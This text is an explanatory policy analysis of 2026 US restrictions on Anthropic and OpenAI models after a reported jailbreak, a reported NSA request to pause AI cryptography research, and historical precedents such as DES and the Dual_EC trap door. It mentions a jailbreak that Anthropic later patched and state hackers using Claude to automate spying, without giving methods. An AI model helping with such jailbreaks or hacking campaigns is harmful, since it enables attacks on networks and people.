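Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order. On 13 June he wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Sacks also denied any link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. On a podcast later that month he partly blamed Amodei's April warnings about Mythos, which he said had "got everyone really worried", though he granted that there was some truth in them.

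A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect protection against jailbreaks proved impossible, a solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Remarks like this damage the government's case more than Anthropic's technical arguments do, because they suggest that officials were judging the company's attitude as well as its model.

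Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to officials making major policy through private letters. Ami Bera, another Democrat on the committee, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

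The cybersecurity executive Danny Jenkins told Fortune that criminals ignore export rules, so the United States would only hold itself back. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing that letting somebody use a model over the internet does not release the technology behind it.

Allied governments had a more practical complaint, because organisations in their countries had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Axios reported that the sudden loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities and left them unsure about relying on American suppliers. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), also from Axios, summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The administration wanted the opposite, and since July 2025 it had been running a programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies, as Axios noted in *Trump's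 AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump present, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

### How well the security reasons fit

The two actions fit the usual security reasons to different degrees.

| Reason | The order to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Partial fit: it took Fable 5 from an unvetted public, but also took Mythos 5 from vetted users | Good fit: approved customers first, everyone else after more testing |
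| Time to defend | Poor fit until 26 June, because defenders lost the models too | Possible fit, but OpenAI did not say whether the customers were defenders |
| Theft or copying | Partial fit: it covered foreign accounts and staff, but treated Britons like Russians | Weak fit: vetting made copying harder for 13 days only |
| Loss of control | Poor fit: American staff could go on using and training models | Poor fit: OpenAI could do the same |

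The ban by nationality is the order's worst feature and the easiest to explain. Fear of misuse gives no reason to single out foreigners, since an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. But before officials mentioned nationality in a letter, they had demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models altogether. They apparently wanted the models offline and used the only quick legal power they had, which happened to apply to exports. So the global shutdown was probably intended, even though the letter did not order it.

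Including Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Its users already faced fewer safeguards, so officials learned almost nothing new about it from Amazon's finding. Suspicion about who was using Mythos explains the decision better. But officials could have asked Anthropic to remove the suspect organisation, as they had done with the telecommunications company, and let the NSA's red teams keep using the model.

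The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak, which fits a concern about that jailbreak better than a broader fear. A patch for one technique does little about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, and the safeguards that Anthropic changed would not stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Officials with those broader fears would have had to value the company's promises of earlier access and closer cooperation more than the patch.

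For OpenAI, 13 days was long enough for further testing and for a few partners to repair browsers, but far too short to protect power grids or water systems.

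## The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research

No public document records the request that the NSA reportedly made in the autumn, whereas the June restrictions are documented in a letter, company announcements and testimony to Congress. Journalists cite unnamed sources for the request, and the agency disputes their reports. Officials have confirmed only that AI companies made the discoveries that reportedly prompted it.

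### Who has said what

On 2 December the NSA (2026) announced that "Frontier SI [super intelligence] companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and that the companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

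Accounts of the earlier conversations come from unnamed people. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help undo encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei says these talks began in the summer. Outsiders cannot check this against the discoveries, because the two companies refuse to publish the exact dates of the discoveries.

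On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that, according to the Times, the agency wanted the companies to halt their work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, which would be less than a complete stop.

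A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that Google's research had effectively stopped in November. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October.

| Claim | Kind of source | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use | Official | NSA |
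| Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately and reported them promptly | Company statement | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The private talks began in the summer | Anonymous | VandeHei |
| The government asked for a pause | Anonymous; the NSA disputes it | New York Times, VandeHei, Reuters |
| Further work was to stay in a small team coordinating with the NSA | Anonymous | New York Times |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused | Anonymous | Reuters; VandeHei found it unclear whether all had |
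| Officials fear that China will steal the research | Anonymous | VandeHei |

Several news organisations reported the request, which is stronger evidence than a single report, but they may all have relied on the same few people. Two on-the-record statements also point towards a request. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued against slowing legitimate research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies seldom argue against something that nobody has proposed. On 6 December, Altman told a podcast that research into code-breaking was a "huge national security issue". He said that how such work was done and "who sees what when" was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". His remarks suggest that officials were already directing the research in some way, though they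 do not show that officials had asked anyone to stop.

It is harder to tell how far the companies complied. Anthropic published new papers on cryptography on 30 November, when, according to Reuters, its work had been on hold for weeks. It may have finished the research earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in use. The joint statement also describes the companies' testing of models' cryptographic skills in the present tense and does not mention a pause.

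### The rules the NSA is considering

The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules for future research, according to the same two Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would see any significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

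Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The usual legal powers don't fit the proposals well. The government often requires clearances from private employees who do sensitive work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical research that a company funds itself. It could make clearances a condition of a federal contract. Officials would probably need a new law, or a bold reading of an existing one, to impose them on a developer that didn't want a contract.

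Foreign researchers would lose the most. If Larkfield's French engineer discovered a weakness in a cipher and the government classified it, she could no longer read her own work without an American clearance. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers now face this prospect. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the research for Americans. A rule meant to keep findings from China could therefore push some of the researchers who could make them to laboratories abroad.

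### What the NSA disputed

Faisal wrote on 4 December that neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, and the agency did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. According to Barrett, the NSA said on 8 December that it isn't slowing AI, and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into the encryption that protects online banking and private messages.

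The NSA's claim that it isn't slowing AI could be true even if it asked companies to pause cryptography research. That research is a small part of what the companies do, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in the middle of the reported pause. If the agency also means that none of its officials asked for any pause, either it or the newspapers' sources are wrong.

Misunderstanding could explain some of the disagreement. An official who told a company to move its research into a small team working with the NSA might sincerely call that coordination, while the researchers left out would call it a halt. The request may also have come from another office. VandeHei wrote that the companies' progress "spooked the NSA", but he attributed the request to the Trump administration as a whole.

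On the evidence so far, someone in the government probably asked at least Anthropic and OpenAI to stop or narrow some cryptographic research. It is much less certain which office asked, how much work the request covered and when the pause was supposed to end. A dated message, or an account from a named recipient, would settle most of this.

### What the companies found

Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Programmers therefore cannot fix them like software bugs, and users will have to switch to encryption built on different mathematics. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries defeat the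 encryption completely or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind it.

The new findings probably concern public-key methods, since officials and companies both recommend switching to post-quantum cryptography in response. Public-key methods, most commonly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key or prove who they are. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods, but not ciphers such as AES, which scramble the messages themselves. The NSA also advised organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms and digital signatures, but it would have given that advice because of quantum computers alone.

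RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one. Anyone can work out in a few minutes that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but RSA-2048, a widely used version, relies on a 617-digit number that no published method can split on ordinary computers in any useful time. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA. Faisal's article states that RSA-2048 was not broken and that the NSA had made its request before the rumours began. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch quickly.

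An encryption method can become much weaker without being broken. By the usual estimate, breaking one RSA-2048 key takes about 2<sup>112</sup> steps, which would take a supercomputer performing a billion billion steps a second roughly 165 million years. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method cut the work to 2<sup>90</sup> steps. The same machine would need 39 years, and 100 such machines would need less than five months. No criminal could afford that, but a large state might consider it for a few very valuable keys. VandeHei's description of companies that could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power would fit a discovery of this kind, but it would also fit one much less useful to an attacker.

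### Anthropic's published papers are a separate matter

The papers Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several of the new post-quantum standards use it. Caputo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on such standards, which independent cryptographers said was not practical. NIST, the civilian agency that sets the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. Johnson noted that the NSA has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the affected algorithms.

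The published attack therefore concerns the new encryption that everyone is supposed to adopt, while the withheld findings concern old encryption still in use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the two are unrelated. According to the Financial Times, as Faisal relays it, the withheld findings, not the papers, prompted the NSA's warning. The warning supports this, because the agency would be unlikely to urge people to switch quickly to the new encryption if that encryption were the worry.

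Many people confused the two anyway, because both came from Anthropic and became public two days apart, while rumours were circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP. This is the mathematical problem of whether every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve, and some solutions to it would undermine much of modern encryption.

### A "significant threat" but not an "immediate and widespread" one

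Officials and companies issued five statements about the withheld findings in four days.

| Date | Who issued it | What they said about the danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA, to the operators and suppliers of classified and military systems | The findings and quantum computing present "a significant threat" | Start moving to post-quantum encryption at once, and replace hardware where necessary |
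| 2 December | NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | The discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" | A faster move to post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | Nothing | A move "as soon as possible" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" | That everyone follow the NSA's steps |
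| 5 December | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Nothing about the flaws | That AI companies "act responsibly" and cooperate with the government |

The NSA signed both government statements of 2 December, which seem to contradict each other. Investors struggled to make sense of them, and bitcoin fell sharply that week. By Saturday an American official had told Axios, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending."

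The two statements can be reconciled. The significant threat the NSA described included both the new findings and the existing danger from quantum computers, whereas the three agencies were describing the findings alone. The statements also covered different periods. The NSA warned about messages that adversaries store now to read later, which is a danger mainly to long-lived secrets.

Many devices check that their built-in software is genuine by using a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The NSA warned that such checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If an air force buys a radio with the old type of key this month and uses it for 20 years, an attack that becomes practical in 2035 will still endanger it. The air force therefore has to act now, even though nobody can attack the radio today.

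These reassurances do not rule out an immediate threat to a few important targets, however. Officials could have written "immediate and widespread" and "to the public" truthfully even if a rich state were able to attack a handful of keys next month, because that threat would not be widespread and might not be one to the public. Nothing public suggests that any state can do this, and the companies' timetable suggests less urgency. They plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier, though this is much sooner than the "several years" they had previously planned.

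Experts had reason to take the warning seriously. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". He and other outsiders have not seen the findings, so they don't know how much computing power an attack would take. The calm statement is the better guide for most people if breaking one key would take 100 supercomputers, but the alarming one is better if a rented data centre would be enough.

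Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which contains the eight companies' shared text, mentions no discovery. In its two sentences, the companies support the government's guidance and offer to help organisations follow it. Clayton, in his statement, reminded AI companies of their promises in the White House Accord, which Trump had called only morally binding, and said that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security and to America's commercial leadership. He may have meant this as thanks, but a company resisting the NSA's proposed rules could have taken it as pressure.

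### The claim that the NSA holds back other models

VandeHei's report that several models were rejected or withdrawn comes with a wider claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. Part of this is well established. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in August that "we want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests.

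The June executive order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers. Senator Budd's office (2026) drew attention to this power. Officials could therefore ask a developer to delay a model without sharing the results that worried them. The developer would find it hard to contest the request and might not be able to explain the delay to its investors.

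Access does not prove refusal, though, and VandeHei is the only source for the refusals. Some of the cases may already be public, since Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 would be enough to count as "several". A long gap between the end of a model's training and its release might reveal others, but developers also delay models because of their own tests, a shortage of chips or a rival's launch. The claim is plausible, given how officials behaved in June, but it is so far unproven.

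### Whether the secrecy is justified

The best reason for secrecy is that the flaw is slow to repair. Naming the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look, and they might then use a capable AI model to find the flaw again without stealing anything. Even a hint would help them, because people search harder for something they know exists. Anthropic and OpenAI accept this reasoning to some extent. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. VandeHei, the main source for the reported fear of Chinese theft, calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

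Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the attempt will fail. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, since foreign AI companies can do the research that Americans cannot. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general. Nobody has said publicly whether any Chinese laboratory is looking for the same weaknesses, and a laboratory that isn't looking for them would gain nothing from the American delay.

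Secrecy also harms defenders. A hospital that must replace its encryption in stages cannot find out which parts are weakest and should be replaced first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out large upgrades. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. This would avoid the NSA's conflict of interest, since it also breaks codes.

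The US government already weighs that conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy. The early public warning counts against the suspicion that the NSA wanted to keep these weaknesses for itself, but the draft rules would strengthen that suspicion again. If the NSA always saw findings first, it could learn of a useful flaw before anyone else could insist on a warning.

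Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and independent experts also oppose the rules, insisting that controls on the research would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but cryptographers have long relied on open testing. People trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. If only researchers with an NSA clearance may try, everyone else has to accept their results without being able to check them.

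These arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the method of attack, less strongly to the name of the algorithm, and hardly to the request. Before 2 December, foreign governments would have learned from news of a pause that American companies had found something worth hiding, but the NSA has since announced that itself. It could now publish the date of any request, the kinds of research it covered and the conditions for ending it, without helping anyone to break a cipher.

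## Earlier requests to hold back research, and what later records showed

Officials' papers about the 2026 pause request remain secret, but many from older disputes of this kind are now public. The closest precedent also involves the NSA and cryptography. The agency had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography in the United States until about 1970. In November 1976, Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two had worked it out without secret material.

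### The NSA and the academics, 1977 to 1981

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association that was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that publishing papers on the subject without government approval might break weapons export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at the magazine *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. One of them, Deborah Shapley, suspected the agency of threatening scientists through someone it could disown.

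Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October, and the government prosecuted no one.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had acted alone. A once-secret NSA history agrees, but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". Critics who thought the agency was behind the letter were apparently mistaken, though they were right about its aims.

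The government also used secrecy orders. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied to patent an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office told him that he risked two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the office did not justify the order or explain how to appeal. The office withdrew the order in June, after protests. A letter that appears to concern this case (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*) attributes the withdrawal to the university's contacts rather than a formal appeal.

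Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. A reader's comment under Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal account of the decision. The NSA's researchers and the staff who protected American communications thought secrecy was pointless because the device used well-known techniques. The operations staff disagreed, and the agency's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". His decision looks like excessive caution rather than a pretext. By 1981, a classified text that the NSA produced for its own staff cited "patent secrecy for trivial devices" as an example of exaggerated harm.

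Inman also wanted a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill made no progress in Congress, so he turned to persuasion. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, in which he warned of "serious dangers" from uncontrolled publication and acknowledged that the agency depended on breaking foreign codes. The 1981 text gave staff much the same reason, which was that American academics might teach foreign governments to protect their messages better. The match between the public and private reasons is good evidence that Inman meant what he said about publication.

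The agency also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposals would damage national security. He suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, ask the NSA for funding instead. The foundation paid for both projects, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university objected to the wording and negotiated different wording for his grant.

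A study group of academics and officials then recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

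Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, of which two worried the NSA, and it settled both cases amicably with the authors. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, puts the count at 25. The system lasted about a decade and never became compulsory. It suited a field of only a few dozen researchers, and it collapsed as commercial uses of cryptography multiplied.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted the new encryption much more slowly than he had feared, and that if he had to decide again he would want strong encryption in use quickly. Hellman also had regrets. He still thought he had been mostly right, but admitted that ego had driven him to publish and that he had come up with his justifications afterwards.

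### DES: stronger tables and a shorter key

Critics also accused the NSA of sabotaging the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the NSA evaluated. The government adopted it in 1977, and banks used it for decades. DES scrambles 64 bits (ones and zeros) at a time in 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Much of its strength comes from eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM changed the tables after the NSA recommended it and, at the agency's request, did not fully explain why. Critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read messages without the key.

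An innocent explanation emerged after 1990, when the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the results differ. In a perfectly even table, a given input difference would produce each of the 16 possible output differences 4 times in 64. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) gives an example from the fifth table in which two output differences occur 12 times each and three never occur. This unevenness reveals information about the key, and the more even the table is, the more messages the attacker needs.

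The attack needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break DES, too many to be practical. Almost every change Biham and Shamir tried made the cipher weaker. One of IBM's designers then disclosed that the team had built DES to resist the attack (Coppersmith, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*). NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* concludes that the changes to the tables made the cipher stronger. IBM and the NSA could not have explained why in 1977 without revealing an attack that other countries might not have known about.

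The critics were right that the key was too short. An attacker can try every possible key if the key is short enough, and each bit removed halves the work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried 88 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the average search would take at that speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search |
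|---|---|---|
| 64 bits, IBM's original plan | 18 quintillion | 3.3 years |
| 56 bits, the standard | 72 quadrillion | 4.7 days |
| 48 bits, what the NSA wanted | 281 trillion | 27 minutes |

IBM said it dropped eight bits from the key because its engineers needed them for error checking. The Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Inman nevertheless said in his 1979 speech that the charge of weakening DES was "totally false". Declassified papers later showed that the agency had asked for 48 bits and compromised on 56. His denial was fair about the tables, but it was misleading about the key length. Inman has since said the aim was to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to break the code.

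The 1981 text told NSA staff that the agency was not breaking DES and knew no better method than trying every key. Its author added that he did not know whether the agency could break it, and would not tell them if he knew.

### Dual_EC: a suspicion that proved justified

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without attacking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the others and relied on two fixed values, P and Q, whose origin nobody explained.

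P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which a computer can easily multiply a point by a number but cannot practically reverse the step. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it gives out a number derived from s × Q and uses s × P to make its next secret. Suppose that the person who chose the two points had secretly picked a number d and set P = d × Q. That person could multiply the output by d and obtain the next secret, because

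d × (s × Q) = s × P.

The trick can be shown with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 15. If s is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next secret is 7 × 15 = 105, which is also d times the output, 3 × 35. Here anybody could find d by dividing 15 by 5, but on an elliptic curve only the person who had set up the points would know it. The real generator left 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities in moments.

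In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that the random-number generator Dual_EC could contain a deliberate weakness, without claiming that anyone had put one there. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. It also reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and later withdrew it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

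Nobody outside the NSA has produced d, the secret number that would open a trap door in Dual_EC, so the case that the agency planted one rests on documents. The case is still strong, because the leaked papers describe the agency's intention to weaken encryption and the mathematics shows how Dual_EC could be used to do it. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 regrettable, but he did not admit to a trap door.

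The method also helped others. That year the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's own version of Q, which made it possible to read protected traffic.

Even before any leak, outsiders had some means of distinguishing DES from Dual_EC. Tests of altered versions of DES showed that its unexplained tables were better than most alternatives. Dual_EC's designers could have generated P and Q by a public procedure that ruled out a hidden d, but they had not done so. The same check is reassuring about ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards. Its designers, mostly academics and company researchers in Europe, had it generate new values for the corresponding public parameters with each key.

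### The double role and the disclosure process

The NSA had the opportunity in both cases because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. Standard-setters need its expertise to make encryption strong, while its codebreakers benefit when foreigners use weak encryption. According to the agency's own history, its staff disagreed about whether to help with DES at all. Some held that, in the long run, securing a country's own messages mattered more than reading an enemy's. Once the agency had decided to help, staff debated how to limit the damage. One argument was that a single dominant standard might drive out competitors and leave fewer ciphers to worry about.

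The Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with a similar choice, whether to disclose a flaw in a widely used product or keep it for spying. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, it works as follows:

1. The agency that has found the flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to respond.
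3. If they disagree, a board drawn from the intelligence, defence, economic and law enforcement agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. It weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If not, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

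The board gives civilian departments a say, but the process has gaps. Agreements with foreign partners or with the sellers of a flaw can keep that flaw out of the process. A weakness in NSA-approved cryptography goes first to the NSA, which then submits it for review.

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure counts trivial and devastating flaws equally. The agency reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows for over five years, until somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Criminals and states then used the tool, most famously in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2020 the agency publicly reported another Windows flaw, which affected how computers verify digital signatures.

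The process governs what officials do with flaws they know about, but not whether a company may keep looking for them, so a pause request like the one in 2026 would not need the board's approval.

### The hydrogen bomb article and the influenza pause

In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews, and believed that officials were using secrecy to shield nuclear policy from debate. A researcher then found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with much the same content. Officials probably did fear that the article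 would harm national security, even though the government had already released similar information.

Biologists faced a similar request in December 2011. Researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. On the advice of a biosecurity board, the US government asked two journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year.

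After studying revised papers and further evidence, the board reversed its advice in March, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. He suspected them of wanting too little restraint rather than too much, and no public record shows whether he was right. The researchers' pause had a public purpose and an announced length, unlike the one reported in 2026, although they extended it well past that length.

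### What the cases can teach

Officials can be honest about one part of a decision and misleading about another, as with the tables and the key of DES. An inquiry into the 2026 request should therefore ask separately about the danger, the scope of the pause and who would see the findings. Outsiders can infer little from silence, because the NSA had a good explanation for the DES tables but kept it secret. They should also read narrow denials closely, because the NSA's statement that it isn't slowing AI might be as accurate and as incomplete as Inman's in 1979.

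Public proof took seven years for Dual_EC, more than a decade for the DES tables and over 40 years for the argument about the voice scrambler. The Senate committee, which could question officials and read secret papers, got much of the DES story right within months, though its summary left out the request for 48 bits. Congress could probably still learn more about the 2026 request this year than the public will learn from declassified papers this decade.

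These cases don't give a reliable rate of deception. They are few, several involve the same agency in the same few years, and the public knows of them because somebody sued, leaked or spent years requesting documents. Nobody knows whether deceptive requests are more or less likely than honest ones to come to light, and the difference could greatly change the apparent rate. Suppose that officials deceive the public in 10 of every 100 requests. If records emerge from half of the deceptive cases but only a tenth of the honest ones, the public will see 5 deceptions among 14 known cases, or 36 per cent. If officials hide their deceptions well, and records emerge from only a tenth of the deceptive cases but half of the honest ones, the public will see 1 deception among 46 known cases, or 2 per cent.

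## Suspicions of retaliation, favouritism and self-interest, and how courts test them

A developer that calls its own technology dangerous may be hoping for regulation that burdens its competitors, or simply for attention. Officials may use a security label to punish a company they dislike or to help one they favour. Judges have closely examined officials' motives in one dispute with an AI developer, the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and they reached different conclusions.

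### Warnings as lobbying and as advertising

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*. He was responding to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written of his "appropriate fear" of more capable AI. Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules that govern them written for their own benefit. Safety tests and lawyers take a much larger share of a start-up's income than of Anthropic's, so strict rules could protect Anthropic from newcomers.

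Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported a California law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about larger rivals. Supporting the law was also easy for Anthropic because the company already did most of what it required.

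Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. He told an alarmed senator that he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Meta gave away open models, so it too had money at stake.

Critics have complained since at least 2019 that AI developers call their models dangerous to get publicity. In February that year, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hype and of spreading fear. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure, and released the full model nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. It had probably overestimated the danger, but that does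 not show that it wanted publicity.

An accurate warning can also help sell the product, because a bank told that a model can break into networks learns how capable the model is. More useful questions are whether outsiders can confirm the danger and what the company loses by warning of it. AISI's tests confirmed that the newest OpenAI models can break into a strongly protected simulated network, so that ability is real. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the general public in April, though scarcity can also be good publicity. If its warnings about Mythos were advertising, they may have hurt the company, since they helped create the alarm that preceded the June order.

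### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

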